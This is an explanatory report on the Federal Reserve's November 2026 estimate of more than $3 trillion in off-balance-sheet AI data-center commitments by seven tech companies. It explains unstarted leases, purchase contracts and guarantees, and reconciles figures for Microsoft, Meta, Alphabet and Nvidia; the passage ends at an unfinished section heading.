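# The Federal Reserve's Count of $3 Trillion in Off-Balance-Sheet AI Commitments

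## What the Federal Reserve reported in November 2026

The Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, publishes a *Financial Stability Report* twice a year. In its 13 November 2026 edition (the November report), the Fed estimated that seven technology companies had made more than $3 trillion in commitments that do not appear as debt in their accounts. The companies are Amazon, Alphabet (the owner of Google), Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Broadcom and Nvidia design chips for artificial intelligence, and the other five build or rent the data centers that house the chips.

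The estimate comes from a new section, "Leverage in the Data Center Buildout", on how companies are paying for those data centers. Leverage means reliance on borrowed money. Lichtenberg (2026) gave the components in the *Fortune* article *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. More than $1 trillion consists of leases not yet commenced, which the companies have signed for property they cannot use yet. More than $2 trillion consists of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. A take-or-pay contract requires a buyer to pay an agreed minimum even if it takes no delivery. A residual value guarantee requires a company to make up the difference if an asset is worth less than an agreed amount on a set date.

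The Fed's Board of Governors uses the report to judge how well the financial system could withstand a shock, according to Newsroom America's *Federal Reserve Board Publishes Financial Stability Report* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Overview* (2026), which opens the May edition, sorts the system's vulnerabilities into four kinds: high asset prices, borrowing by businesses and households, leverage among financial firms, and funding risks, meaning the danger that lenders withdraw money a firm depends on. It separates these standing weaknesses from near-term risks, which are events, such as a sudden fall in share prices, that could turn a weakness into losses.

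The data center section belongs with the vulnerabilities. In it, the Fed described who would owe money to whom if demand for AI fell. It did not predict that demand would fall or that any of the seven companies would fail to pay.

### Why a signed promise need not be a debt

A balance sheet lists what a company owns (its assets) and what it owes (its liabilities) on a single day. Assets include cash, buildings, servers, and money that customers have yet to pay, while liabilities include bonds, bank loans, and unpaid bills. The value left after subtracting liabilities from assets is called equity and belongs to the shareholders. Lenders look closely at the liabilities because a company that cannot pay them goes bankrupt, however promising its business is.

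In accounting, a promise to pay becomes a liability only once something has happened that leaves the company owing the money. If a company sells a $1 billion bond, investors hand over the cash that day, so its assets and liabilities each rise by $1 billion. If it also signs a contract to rent a data center for 15 years at $100 million a year, starting in 2028 when a developer is due to finish the building, it has promised $1.5 billion. But on the day of signing the developer has delivered nothing, and if the building is never finished, the rent normally never falls due. The company therefore records neither an asset nor a liability at that point, and describes the lease in the notes to its accounts.

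Orders for goods and services are treated the same way. According to *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026), an article on the site Second Order, a contract for servers, power or buildings stays off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers.

Guarantees stay off the balance sheet for another reason. The event that would trigger payment may never occur, and a company generally records a liability only once it judges payment to be probable. Meta, for example, has guaranteed part of the future value of a data center campus in Louisiana. It told its investors that payments under the guarantee "are not probable, and therefore no liability has been recorded to date" (quoted in Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *How to Read an AI Headline*).

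Promises of these kinds are off-balance-sheet obligations, which may require payment later but which the company does not record as liabilities today. The term has been loosely associated with fraud since the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Companies disclose most of the obligations in the Fed's count, so outsiders can add them up. Analysts at the bank Goldman Sachs did so by going through the footnotes company by company, as Bao Yilong (鲍奕龙) reported in *天量资本开支的“来源”* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. However, the usual measures of indebtedness do not include the amounts in the footnotes.

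Some of these commitments will eventually move onto the balance sheet. Once a tenant can use a building, it records a liability for the remaining rent and an asset for the right to use the property. Much of the $1 trillion of leases will therefore become recorded liabilities as developers finish the buildings, even if none of the seven companies signs anything new.

### Commitments against debt, 2020 to 2026

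A Fed bar chart shows the companies' debt and off-balance-sheet commitments from 2020 to the second quarter of 2026. It has separate series for debt and for leases not yet commenced, and a combined series for guarantees and contract commitments. Cape Fear Advisors read the mid-2026 bars as about $1.0 trillion of leases and about $2.07 trillion of guarantees and contracts, for a total of $3.07 trillion. They also rebuilt the total from each company's filing nearest to 30 June and got $3.18 trillion. The two totals are close enough to trust the size of the Fed's figure, although the Fed's staff did not state exactly which contracts they included in the combined series.

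Sources disagree about the seven companies' debt. Michael Barr, a member of the Board of Governors, cited the November report in a speech in Milan on 16 November. Lichtenberg quoted him as saying that the companies' debt "is expected to exceed $800 billion before year's end", which implies that it was still below that level when he spoke. But EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) puts the debt above $800 billion in the second quarter. The two statements cannot both be true of the same measure. They may define debt differently, since some analysts include liabilities from leases that have started and others do not. Together, the two accounts support no estimate more precise than about $800 billion.

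The uncertainty about debt changes the comparison little. The off-balance-sheet obligations are 3.8 times as large as debt if debt is $800 billion, and 3.5 times as large if it is a tenth higher, at $880 billion. The Fed warned against relying on such ratios because it added up the commitments at face value, without discounting payments due many years from now.

In Milan, Barr also said that the commitments had grown faster than the companies' recorded debt, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). Bank analysts have tracked the same footnotes for several years, and their counts give a rough idea of the growth rates, though each bank covers a slightly different group of companies.

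Lease commitments grew fastest. By Goldman's count, which Bao reported, the big cloud companies had about $1.5 trillion of them, up from about $200 billion five years earlier, or roughly 50 percent growth a year. About $1 trillion of the total was for leases that had not started, compared with the $750 billion Goldman had counted a month before. Zhao Ying (赵颖), in *AI资本局：详解“长期承诺”*, reported an earlier Morgan Stanley count in which the unstarted leases of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from about $240 billion to about $675 billion in twelve months.

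Morgan Stanley put total purchase commitments, which are contracts to buy goods or services in the future, at $644 billion for those five companies and Nvidia. That was more than double the total a year earlier and about six times the total five years earlier, an average increase of about 43 percent a year. By the end of March 2026, the bank's total had reached $982 billion.

Debt grew more slowly. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle alone reported more than $180 billion of borrowings in their accounts for mid-2021. Even if the other four companies owed nothing then and the seven now owe $880 billion, the higher figure, their debt has grown less than fivefold. Barr's claim therefore holds over five years, by a clear margin for both leases and purchases. It may not hold over every shorter period, because the companies' borrowing has recently sped up sharply.

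All three series stem from capital expenditure, which is what a company pays for long-lived things such as buildings and servers. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a paper for the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, put the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. The projection for 2026 is above $800 billion, which for the first time exceeds the cash that the five companies' operations bring in. A company in that position can borrow, or it can promise to rent a data center that someone else builds and owns, and the seven companies have done both.

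The chart ends in June, and the leases have kept growing since. In late November, *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) put the total for the five cloud companies alone at about $1.3 trillion.

### The Fed's other debt figures

The November report also contains several figures for ordinary debt, which press accounts often confuse with the $3 trillion. These figures measure different things and cover different borrowers.

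| Amount | Who owes it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| More than $3 trillion | The seven companies | Promises not recorded as debt, at face value, mid-2026 |
| About $800 billion | The seven companies | Recorded debt, whatever the money was for |
| More than $1.1 trillion | Borrowers of all kinds | Public debt tied to advanced computing and still outstanding, October 2026 |
| More than $680 billion | Borrowers of all kinds | New debt tied to advanced computing, issued in 2026 up to October |

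"Advanced computing" is the Fed's term for the chips, servers and data centers that AI runs on. Borrowers raised the $680 billion in ten months of 2026. That is about five times the $130 billion they raised for the same purpose in all of 2023. The other three amounts are totals that build up over years. If the $680 billion and the $1.1 trillion cover the same sort of debt, about three-fifths of the outstanding debt is less than a year old.

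These borrowers also account for a growing share of new corporate bonds. According to Fed figures reported by Lichtenberg, advanced computing accounted for less than 6 percent of the investment-grade bonds that nonfinancial companies issued in 2023 and about 31 percent in 2026. Rating agencies give the investment-grade label to borrowers they consider unlikely to default. The $1.1 trillion is a minimum because it leaves out private credit, which is lending by funds and insurers outside banks and public bond markets. The Fed said that sizeable deals in that market make the full amount hard to measure.

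The $1.1 trillion and the $3 trillion can't be added to get the AI industry's total obligations, because some of the same money would be counted twice. A developer that builds a data center for one of the seven companies often borrows the construction money on the strength of the signed lease. The developer's bond then counts toward the $1.1 trillion and the tenant's rent toward the $3 trillion, even though the rent pays off the bond. The $800 billion and the $1.1 trillion also overlap, since a bond that Meta sells to pay for servers would count in both.

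According to *美联储发布重磅报告* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai), the Fed also found that borrowing was shifting from corporate bonds alone towards a mixture of public and private loans, structured credit (securities that pool loans and divide up the risk) and finance for single projects. The Fed compared the buildout with the internet and telecommunications boom of the late 1990s and judged that investment may soon exceed the pace of that boom. One difference is that, at least until 2026, the largest cloud companies had enough cash coming in to do much of their building with little debt.

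### How new the Fed's attention is

Barr's speech did much to spread the $3 trillion figure. Three days after the November report, he put the "potential maximum nominal value" of the obligations above $3 trillion. That wording means that the amount is a ceiling, that some of it may never fall due, and that it ignores the time value of money. He was more worried about how little outsiders can see of the obligations than about their size. He argued that when sentiment turns, investors may sell more heavily because "it is hard to know where risk resides".

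Data centers were only one of Barr's subjects. Barr (2026), in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*, began by noting that this was his fourth speech devoted entirely to AI in a year. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) focused mostly on other dangers he raised: trading models that all move the same way at once, algorithms that learn to manipulate markets, and banks that cannot tell whether a customer authorised an AI agent to act on an account. On the same day, the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, said Board staff had begun to model AI scenarios ranging from a growth boom to a disappointment.

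Lichtenberg called the November report the Fed's "first close look" at how companies are financing the AI buildout, because none of the previous five editions, which go back to 2024, had a section on it. The closest was a discussion of AI and algorithmic trading in the November 2025 edition.

Summaries of the two most recent of those editions support his account. In November 2025 the Fed's concern with AI was about share prices. WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025), an article from the Wisconsin accountants' institute, reports that some 30 percent of the market professionals the Fed surveyed named AI as a possible shock. They worried that enthusiasm for AI had driven up stocks and could reverse. A year later the figure was 87 percent, and complex AI financing had joined the list of worries. Orrick's *Fed releases its semiannual Financial Stability Report* (2026), a law firm's digest of the May 2026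 edition, includes among its key findings high share valuations, low corporate bond spreads (the extra interest that companies pay over the government) and a fall in private debt relative to the size of the economy.

Some Fed officials had raised concerns a year before the report. In November 2025 the Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, said that AI companies seemed to be borrowing more. He warned that if the trend continued, "leverage in the AI sector could increase", along with the losses if sentiment shifted. Treasury Today reported his remarks together with a speech that month by Lisa Cook, who chairs the Board's committee on financial stability. Cook said that private credit was not a danger in itself but that off-balance-sheet financing concerned her. Neither official gave a total for this financing.

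The Fed's usual gauge of corporate borrowing, which it tracks in each edition of the report, is business debt as a share of the economy. In November 2026 that ratio was still edging down, though it remained in the top quarter of its historical range. The ratio excludes unstarted leases and undelivered orders because they are not debt, so it could keep falling while the seven companies signed $3 trillion of such contracts.

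## Leases that are signed but have not started

Unstarted leases make up about a third of the Fed's $3 trillion, and they are the part most certain to turn into recorded liabilities.

### From signature to payment

US companies account for leases under ASC 842, a standard issued in 2016 by the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that writes American accounting rules. Before it took effect for listed companies in 2019, a tenant could keep an ordinary property lease off its balance sheet for the whole life of the lease. Under ASC 842 nearly every lease longer than a year goes on the balance sheet, but only from the day it starts. A signed lease stays off the balance sheet until then, which may be a few weeks for an office and can be several years for a data center.

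A small project in Texas shows the usual order of events. The developer Giga Energy broke ground on a 60-megawatt data center in July 2026. In November it announced a ten-year lease worth about $1 billion with an AI cloud company it did not name (EconoTimes, *Giga Energy Secures About $1 Billion Lease for Texas AI Data Center*, 2026). Giga expects the campus to be ready in spring 2027, and the tenant records no liability until then.

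Under the standard, a lease commences when the landlord makes the property available for the tenant to use. For a data center, Sean explains, that means a finished building with working cooling and power. Commencement doesn't depend on when the lease is signed or when the tenant first pays rent, which may be later if the landlord grants a rent-free period. The handover can also fall on a different day from when the site is technically ready to run servers. The technology news site BTW Media notes that Microsoft does not disclose how its contracts define the handover.

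On the day the lease starts, the tenant records a liability equal to the present value of the remaining rent, which is the future payments discounted at an interest rate. It also records an asset of about the same size. The discount rate is the rate built into the lease if the tenant can work that out. Otherwise it is the rate the tenant would pay to borrow a similar sum, with collateral, over a similar period. Interest then adds to the liability each year, and rent payments reduce it.

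As an exception, a tenant that controls the building during construction must treat it as its own and record the construction costs as they arise. A tenant has this control if, for instance, it has the right to buy the half-finished structure at any time. In the leases the Fed counted, the developer keeps control until handover.

Suppose a company signs a lease today for 15 annual payments of $10 billion. The developer will hand over the building in two years, the first payment falls due a year after that, and the interest rate is 5 percent. Measured at commencement, a payment due *n* years later is worth $10 billion ÷ 1.05ⁿ. The first is therefore worth $9.5 billion and the fifteenth $4.8 billion. Adding up all 15 gives

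$10 billion × (1 − 1.05⁻¹⁵) ÷ 0.05 ≈ $103.8 billion.

| Years from now | Event | Amount in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company signs | $150 billion, in the notes only |
| 2 | The developer hands over the building | $103.8 billion liability and a matching asset |
| 3 | First payment | $99.0 billion liability |
| 10 | Eighth payment | $57.9 billion liability |
| 17 | Fifteenth payment | No liability left |

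In year 3, interest adds $5.2 billion to the liability and the payment subtracts $10 billion, leaving $99.0 billion. Discounting the $103.8 billion for the two years of construction as well gives the lease's cost on the day the company signs, about $94 billion. This is the fairest measure of the burden at signing, but the company never reports it. The Fed's total would include this lease at $150 billion.

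The result depends heavily on the interest rate. At 7 percent, the liability at commencement would be about $91 billion. A company with weaker credit borrows at higher rates, so it records a smaller liability than a stronger company for the same rent.

Microsoft's accounts show the same effect. In June 2025 the company owed $60.5 billion in future payments on one class of leases that had already started. It subtracted $14.3 billion of interest and recorded a liability of $46.2 billion, about 24 percent less than the total payments.

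Those were finance leases, which resemble a purchase on credit. A lease is often classified this way because it covers most of the asset's useful life, and many companies set the threshold at 75 percent. Other leases are operating leases. Both types create a liability when the lease starts, but Microsoft includes only finance leases in the capital expenditure it reports to investors.

The distinction became important in July 2026, when Microsoft raised the estimated life of its data centers from 15 years to 25. A 15-year lease used to cover the whole life of such a building but now covers 60 percent of it, so it can count as an operating lease. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors that more of the company's future leases would be operating leases, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*. As a result, Microsoft lowered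 its forecast of capital expenditure for 2026 from about $190 billion to about $175 billion. Its underlying investment plans had not changed, according to BTW Media, so capital expenditure alone would give the false impression that Microsoft had cut its investment.

### When a renewal period counts

To calculate a lease liability, the tenant first has to determine the length of the lease. It counts the years it cannot cancel, and adds a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew. Relevant factors include whether the renewal rent is a bargain and whether moving out would mean abandoning expensive equipment. The standard sets no percentage for "reasonably certain", but Lichtenberg (2026), reporting on a study by the rating agency Moody's in *Moody's flags $662 billion risk*, put the threshold at more than 70 percent.

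The test can greatly change the figures. Suppose the company in the example signs for five years instead of 15, with two options to renew for five years at the same rent, and believes there is a 60 percent chance that it will renew. That chance is too low for the renewal periods to count, so the notes would show $50 billion instead of $150 billion, and the liability at commencement would be $43 billion instead of $104 billion. Yet the company may well stay for all 15 years and pay the full $150 billion. Renewal options that fail the test therefore reduce both the Fed's count and the liability on the balance sheet.

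AI companies have a practical reason to want short leases with renewal options. American data center leases have traditionally run 10 to 15 years, Moody's found, while the chips and other equipment in an AI data center last about four to six. A tenant with a five-year lease can wait until its chips wear out and then decide whether the building suits the next generation, which may need more power or a different kind of cooling. Because nobody knows what that generation will need, the tenant can also argue in good faith that renewal is not reasonably certain. Landlords still need enough income to justify the cost of construction, and many accept a short lease only if the tenant guarantees part of the building's future value.

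Still, many recent leases are long. In July 2026 Meta signed about $68 billion of data center leases with terms of 18 to 20 years, according to BTW Media. Microsoft's unstarted leases run from one to 20 years, and in 2025 Alphabet gave a range of one to 25 years. These ranges don't show how much of the money is in short leases, so the amount of rent that the renewal rule leaves out is unknown.

The same test can also increase the reported amount. Alphabet's $42.6 billion of unstarted leases for the third quarter of 2025 included the price of an option to buy, because Alphabet considered itself reasonably certain to exercise it.

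### The amounts by company

Microsoft had the most unstarted leases by value in mid-2026, at $329.1 billion on 30 June. They start between July 2026 and June 2033 (Microsoft's 2027 to 2033 fiscal years), according to The Star's *Microsoft sees strong cash flow, lower capex* (2026). Microsoft added that some still depend on contractual conditions, so part of the total is less certain.

Meta had $279.0 billion of unstarted leases on 30 June. Press reports gave about $347 billion, which would put it ahead of Microsoft, but they included the $68 billion of leases Meta signed in July. The June figure is the right one for comparing the two companies on the same day. Some of it is for things other than whole buildings. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its accounts for March 2026, also lists network infrastructure and colocations, which are spaces in data centers that several tenants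 share.

Cape Fear Advisors counted $1.14 trillion in signed leases that had not started across all seven companies, using the filings nearest 30 June. That is somewhat higher than the roughly $1.0 trillion on the Fed's chart. Subtracting the June figures for Microsoft and Meta leaves about $530 billion for the other five companies. Most of that presumably belongs to Oracle, Amazon and Alphabet, since Broadcom and Nvidia do not run large clouds.

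金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026) reports that Meta's total rose to $355.7 billion in the following quarter. Sean calculates the increase at 27.5 percent, which is correct measured from June's $279 billion. But $68 billion of the $77 billion increase came from the July leases that the press had already counted. Compared with the $347 billion figure, Meta's total rose only about 2.5 percent.

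Alphabet's unstarted leases rose 53.2 percent in the same quarter, the larger percentage increase of the two. A year earlier, its total was comparatively small, at $23.9 billion in the second quarter of 2025 and $42.6 billion in the third.

The companies will take on these liabilities at different speeds. Oracle expects its leases to start between the second quarter of its 2027 fiscal year and its 2029 fiscal year, which ends in May 2029. Microsoft's latest range extends to its 2034 fiscal year and Meta's to 2036. If Oracle's developers keep to schedule, all its lease commitments will reach its balance sheet within about three years, while some of Meta's will stay in the notes for a decade. Most of the companies give only a range of start dates and a single total, so the timing can only be estimated roughly, but Amazon splits its amount by year.

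### From $662 billion to $1.3 trillion

In a study published in February 2026, Moody's accounting analysts David Gonzales and Alastair Drake found $969 billion of future lease payments as of the end of 2025 in the disclosures of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Of this, $662 billion was for leases that had not started, equal to 113 percent of the five companies' debt as Moody's measures it. That percentage implies debt of about $586 billion.

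Gonzales told Lichtenberg that the companies "have not yet received the services to trigger this liability", but that they would receive them. He did not accuse the companies of hiding anything. But Moody's criticized the accounting result in the study. It argued that the recorded liability probably leaves out some plausible outcomes, and that large lease commitments limit what a company can do if conditions in the AI industry change. Moody's said it might add an amount of its own to the companies' debt, based on the cash it expects them to pay.

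In November 2026, Sean counted $1.3 trillion for the same five companies, almost double Moody's $662 billion, after roughly nine more months of reporting. This growth is far faster than the five-year average of about 50 percent a year that Goldman measured for all lease commitments.

Microsoft and Meta accounted for much of the increase. Most of their growth came between the end of March and the end of June, when they added nearly $230 billion combined. Microsoft's unstarted leases rose from $196.6 billion to $329.1 billion, and Meta's rose from $182.9 billion to $279.0 billion. Microsoft's quarterly rise was its largest ever, according to 中财网's *微软AI数据中心新租赁激增 单季超1300亿美元* (2026), and it followed a pause in new leasing that had lasted for most of 2025.

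Headlines such as The Irish Times' *Microsoft signs $130bn in data centre leases* (2026) treated the increase in Microsoft's total as the value of its new leases. But the total also rises when existing leases are revised upward, and it falls when leases start or are cancelled. Microsoft publishes only the net result. Since some leases probably started during the quarter, it may well have signed more than $130 billion in new ones.

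Few of the leases seem to have started. Microsoft's capital expenditure that quarter was $41 billion, of which $5.6 billion was for finance leases. Even allowing for discounting and for operating leases, which the $5.6 billion excludes, Microsoft was signing leases much faster than developers were completing buildings. Microsoft said that demand for its cloud services still exceeded its capacity, and a lease can secure scarce land and electricity years before the tenant can use them, which helps explain why it signed so many at once. It is hard to tell from the dollar amounts how much computing capacity Microsoft will get, because it does not disclose how much power comes with the leases.

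### If the building is late or the tenant backs out

How binding an unstarted lease is depends on which side fails to keep to it.

If the developer is late, the tenant normally owes no rent, because rent begins only after handover. If the building in the earlier example takes three years instead of two and the payments start a year later, the notes still show $150 billion, but the present value of the lease falls from $94 billion to about $90 billion. Large commercial leases often also give the tenant a rent credit for each day of delay. Many set a final deadline, after which the tenant can end the lease without penalty. The contract may extend that deadline for causes outside the developer's control, and the two sides can easily disagree about whether a late grid connection is one of them.

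Delay can still be expensive for the tenant. It may have ordered chips under separate contracts, and those chips will arrive on time and lose value in storage until the building is ready. Chips have a useful life of four to six years, so a year in storage uses up about a fifth of it. A tenant with more customers than capacity also loses sales. So a tenant that needs the building will usually accept a delay, while one that regrets the lease has good reason to hold the developer to the deadline.

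Some leases could also lapse because a condition is not met. A contract might require the developer to obtain a permit or a power supply by a certain date. Microsoft has not said how much of its $329.1 billion is subject to conditions or what they are, so outsiders cannot tell how much could lapse this way.

A tenant that simply changes its mind generally has no right to cancel if the developer is on schedule and has met the conditions. The fact that the tenant has not yet recorded a liability is not a defence. If it cancels anyway, it breaches the contract, and the landlord could claim its loss, which leases and courts commonly measure as the agreed rent minus what the landlord can get from someone else.

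In the example, suppose the developer finds another tenant at $7 billion a year. It loses $3 billion a year for 15 years, which is worth about $31 billion at the planned start date. If nobody else wants the building, its claim against the original tenant could approach the full $104 billion, less whatever it saves by not finishing the building. Cancelling early therefore reduces the claim, since a developer that has only cleared the land can stop before spending most of the money. The tenant could also try to sublet, or negotiate a fee to be released. But developers borrow against these leases, and their lenders will often have to agree to any release.

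The cost of backing out depends on the state of the market. If one company has misjudged its own needs while others are short of space, it might get out of the lease cheaply. If demand for AI computing has fallen across the industry, many tenants will want to cancel at once and landlords will have few replacement tenants. A company in that position would record a loss as soon as payment became probable and it could estimate the amount, even though the lease had never appeared on its balance sheet.

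## Contracts to buy chips, power and computing capacity

Purchase contracts are the largest part of the Fed's total. Cape Fear Advisors put them at $1.93 trillion, about 61 percent of its own $3.18 trillion total. Alphabet ($707 billion) and Nvidia ($279 billion) account for about half of the $1.93 trillion.

The contracts are so large because chips, memory and electricity are scarce, and suppliers are reluctant to build factories or power plants based only on a forecast of demand. A buyer that promises to buy several years of output secures its supply, and the supplier can borrow against the order to pay for construction.

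### What a buyer owes if it needs only half

How binding a purchase commitment is depends on what the buyer must pay if its plans change.

Suppose a company orders 1,000 servers at $100,000 each, for $100 million in all, and then finds that it needs only 500.

| Type of contract | What the buyer pays | Amount paid for servers it does not need |
|---|---|---|
| Firm order that it cannot cancel | $100 million | $50 million |
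| Take-or-pay contract with an 80 percent minimum | $80 million | $30 million |
| Order it can cancel for a 10 percent fee | $55 million | $5 million |

Under the firm order, the buyer owns the surplus servers. If it can resell them for $60,000 each, it recovers $30 million and loses $20 million. Under the take-or-pay contract, it pays for 800 servers whether it takes 500 or 800. It could take the extra 300 and resell them too. But take-or-pay contracts are common for electricity, which is hard to store, so a buyer that can't use all the power it paid for may get nothing for the rest. Some contracts let the buyer take the missed amount later.

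If a buyer refuses delivery under a firm order, the seller can normally claim only its loss (here $20 million), as a landlord can when a tenant breaks a lease. American courts have generally treated the payment under a take-or-pay contract as part of the agreed price, so the seller can demand the full minimum without proving a loss. The gap between the two claims narrows in a slump, because the seller's loss on the surplus servers rises towards $50 million.

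Contracts often combine these terms. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the US securities regulator, describes energy agreements that last from two to 26 years and generally have take-or-pay minimums and substantial fees for ending them early. Nvidia (2026) lets its suppliers buy materials on its behalf before it places firm orders. Until it places those orders, it can in some cases cancel, reschedule or adjust the arrangement, possibly at extra cost, so its $279 billion includes some commitments that it could still reduce.

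Press accounts of the November report describe the Fed's second category too narrowly, as take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. Alphabet uses "take-or-pay" only for its energy contracts, which are a small part of its total. Cape Fear Advisors found just $115 billion of guarantees at the seven companies, so the Fed could hardly have reached $2 trillion without also counting ordinary supply agreements.

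### Why an undelivered order is not a liability

An order stays off the buyer's balance sheet before delivery because the supplier still has to deliver and the buyer still has to pay. Accountants call this an executory contract. If a buyer agrees to pay $100 million for servers worth about that much, its right to receive them offsets its promise to pay, so signing doesn't change its net worth. If it pays before delivery, it records the prepayment as an asset.

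On 30 June 2026, Alphabet had $707.0 billion of long-term commitments. That was 24 times the $29.1 billion it owed for property and equipment it had already received, and two and a half times all the liabilities on its balance sheet, including debt.

Under US rules, a company with a firm commitment to buy inventory (goods it will sell or build into its products) must record a loss once it can no longer expect to recover the agreed price, even if the goods haven't been delivered. If the buyer in the example is a dealer and the 500 surplus servers will sell for only $60,000 each, it immediately records a $20 million loss and a matching liability. It records no loss if its own customers have signed firm contracts at prices that cover the cost.

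US rules, under which the seven companies report, have no general equivalent for servers or electricity that a company will use itself. A cloud company with too many servers on order would normally record nothing until it ended the contract and owed a fee, or took delivery and had to write down their value. The stricter international rules require a company to record a liability for any contract whose unavoidable costs exceed its benefits.

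If demand for AI fell, losses on existing orders would therefore tend to appear first at Nvidia, which buys parts to sell finished systems, and later at the cloud companies that use those systems. Alphabet is partly in both groups because in the second quarter of 2026 it began recording revenue from selling systems built around its own AI chips. Its inventory rose from $2.4 billion to $10.0 billion in the first half of that year.

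### The H20 charge

Nvidia recorded such a loss in 2025. It had designed a chip called the H20 for Chinese customers, with performance low enough to meet US export limits. In April the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the chip to China. Nvidia was left with H20 inventory and commitments to buy more parts, and took a charge of about $4.5 billion in the quarter that ended on 27 April. It had warned that the charge could reach $5.5 billion, but it was able to reuse some of the materials.

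Nvidia's July 2026 accounts are consistent with a charge of that size. They give figures for the first half and second quarter of fiscal 2026, and the difference between them shows that Nvidia took charges of about $3.0 billion for excess purchase obligations and $2.3 billion for inventory it already held in the first quarter, which ended in April. The $5.3 billion total covers all its products. If the $4.5 billion H20 charge included only these two kinds of charge, at least $2.2 billion of it was for goods that Nvidia had ordered but not yet received. The effect on profit was large, as Nvidia kept 60.5 percent of its revenue after product costs that quarter, compared with 72.4 percent in the next.

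A year later, Nvidia took a smaller charge of $0.4 billion for excess inventory and purchase obligations for the H200, a more powerful chip. The US government had licensed Nvidia to sell limited numbers of the H200 to Chinese customers, but the Chinese government restricted the purchases.

Government restrictions caused both losses, so the losses are poor evidence of how likely a general fall in AI demand is, but they show how quickly a commitment can become a loss when a product loses its market. In July 2026 Nvidia's recorded liability for excess purchase obligations was $2.1 billion, less than 1 percent of its supply commitments. Nvidia bases this liability on its own sales forecast, so the amount would stay low until Nvidia changed the forecast.

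### Reconciling the published figures

The two published totals for Alphabet differ by about $100 billion, as do the two for Nvidia. Alphabet's totals have the same date but cover different contracts, while Nvidia's differ in both date and the contracts they cover.

| Figure | Date | Contracts included |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, $707.0 billion | 30 June 2026 | Fixed or guaranteed payments under contracts with more than a year left |
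| Alphabet, $811.0 billion | 30 June 2026 | The same contracts, plus open purchase orders and other obligations |
| Nvidia, $279 billion | 26 July 2026 | Supply and manufacturing capacity only |
| Nvidia, $182 billion | Probably 26 April 2026 | Supply and capacity ($119 billion), plus other commitments |

#### Alphabet

The $104.0 billion gap between Alphabet's figures consists mainly of purchase orders with earlier delivery dates. Alphabet classed $200.7 billion of the $811.0 billion as short-term. Even if the whole gap falls due within a year, at least about $97 billion of that short-term amount must come from the long-term contracts. The larger figure is the better measure of Alphabet's total orders, while the smaller one better measures its commitments under long-term contracts.

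Most of the $707.0 billion is for long-term supply agreements, which Alphabet expects to complete by about the end of 2030. Spread evenly over four and a half years, the full amount would be about $157 billion a year. Alphabet's capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 was $80.6 billion, or $161 billion at an annual rate. The two amounts do not cover exactly the same purchases, but they suggest that Alphabet has already committed to buying at close to its current pace for years.

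It has relied on purchase contracts far more than on leases. Its unstarted leases came to $85.2 billion on the same date, about an eighth of its long-term purchase commitments. Microsoft's unstarted leases were almost four times as large.

In both figures, Alphabet counts only the minimum quantity or price when a contract has variable terms, and it leaves out power agreements that have no minimum. If it uses more power or equipment than the minimum, it will pay more than the disclosed amount.

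#### Nvidia

The $182 billion comes from a *Wall Street Journal* count, which MacroMicro, a financial research site, dates to mid-August. Nvidia filed its July accounts on 26 August, so the latest quarterly filing available to the *Journal* was for April, when Nvidia's supply commitments were $119 billion. The other $63 billion must therefore have come from other types of contract, probably including leases and cloud services.

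Supply commitments then rose by $160 billion in three months, to $279 billion. That was more than five times the total nine months earlier, in October 2025, which was $50.3 billion according to the extracts from Nvidia's filings in *Wiki/Primary documents*. Nvidia also committed itself further ahead. In October 2025 it expected to pay nearly the whole amount by January 2027. Of the $279 billion, it expected to pay $92 billion by January 2027, $87 billion in the following fiscal year, $88 billion in the year after that and $12 billion later. Most of the money is for memory and manufacturing facilities.

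Nvidia's customers do not seem to have committed themselves for as long as Nvidia has. In July, Nvidia expected only $3.2 billion of further revenue from customer contracts longer than a year, and it had already received or billed most of that money. That figure excludes shorter contracts, and Nvidia may have good private information about what its customers plan to buy. But it has promised to pay suppliers $187 billion after January 2027, and if demand falls in that period, it appears to be protected mostly by its forecasts and any orders it can still adjust.

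Nvidia buys computing capacity as well as parts. In July, it had $29 billion of cloud service agreements for its own research and software, and another $36 billion of agreements with smaller AI cloud companies under a business model it introduced that quarter. Under this model, the cloud company buys Nvidia's hardware, and Nvidia commits to rent computing capacity from it, typically for six years. If the cloud company finds a customer willing to pay more, it can sell the capacity to that customer instead. Nvidia's commitment falls as other customers use the capacity. Nvidia would therefore pay the most when these cloud companies had the most trouble finding other customers, which is also when its chip sales would probably be weak.

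In November, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Nvidia's commitments had reached $390 billion, or $540 billion counting all its commitments to suppliers and customers. If the $390 billion covers only supply and capacity, it is comparable to July's $279 billion, and the rise would be 40 percent in a quarter. If it also includes cloud agreements, unstarted leases, planned investments in other companies and capital expenditure, it is comparable to the wider total of $366 billion that Nvidia reported in July, and the rise would be about 7 percent.

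These choices about Alphabet and Nvidia alone could change the $1.93 trillion estimate for all seven companies by close to a tenth in either direction. Cape Fear Advisors used $707.0 billion for Alphabet and $279 billion for Nvidia. Using Alphabet's larger figure and adding Nvidia's cloud agreements and capital expenditure would raise the estimate to about $2.1 trillion. Using Nvidia's April figure for supply would lower it to about $1.8 trillion.

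### How much of this is AI spending

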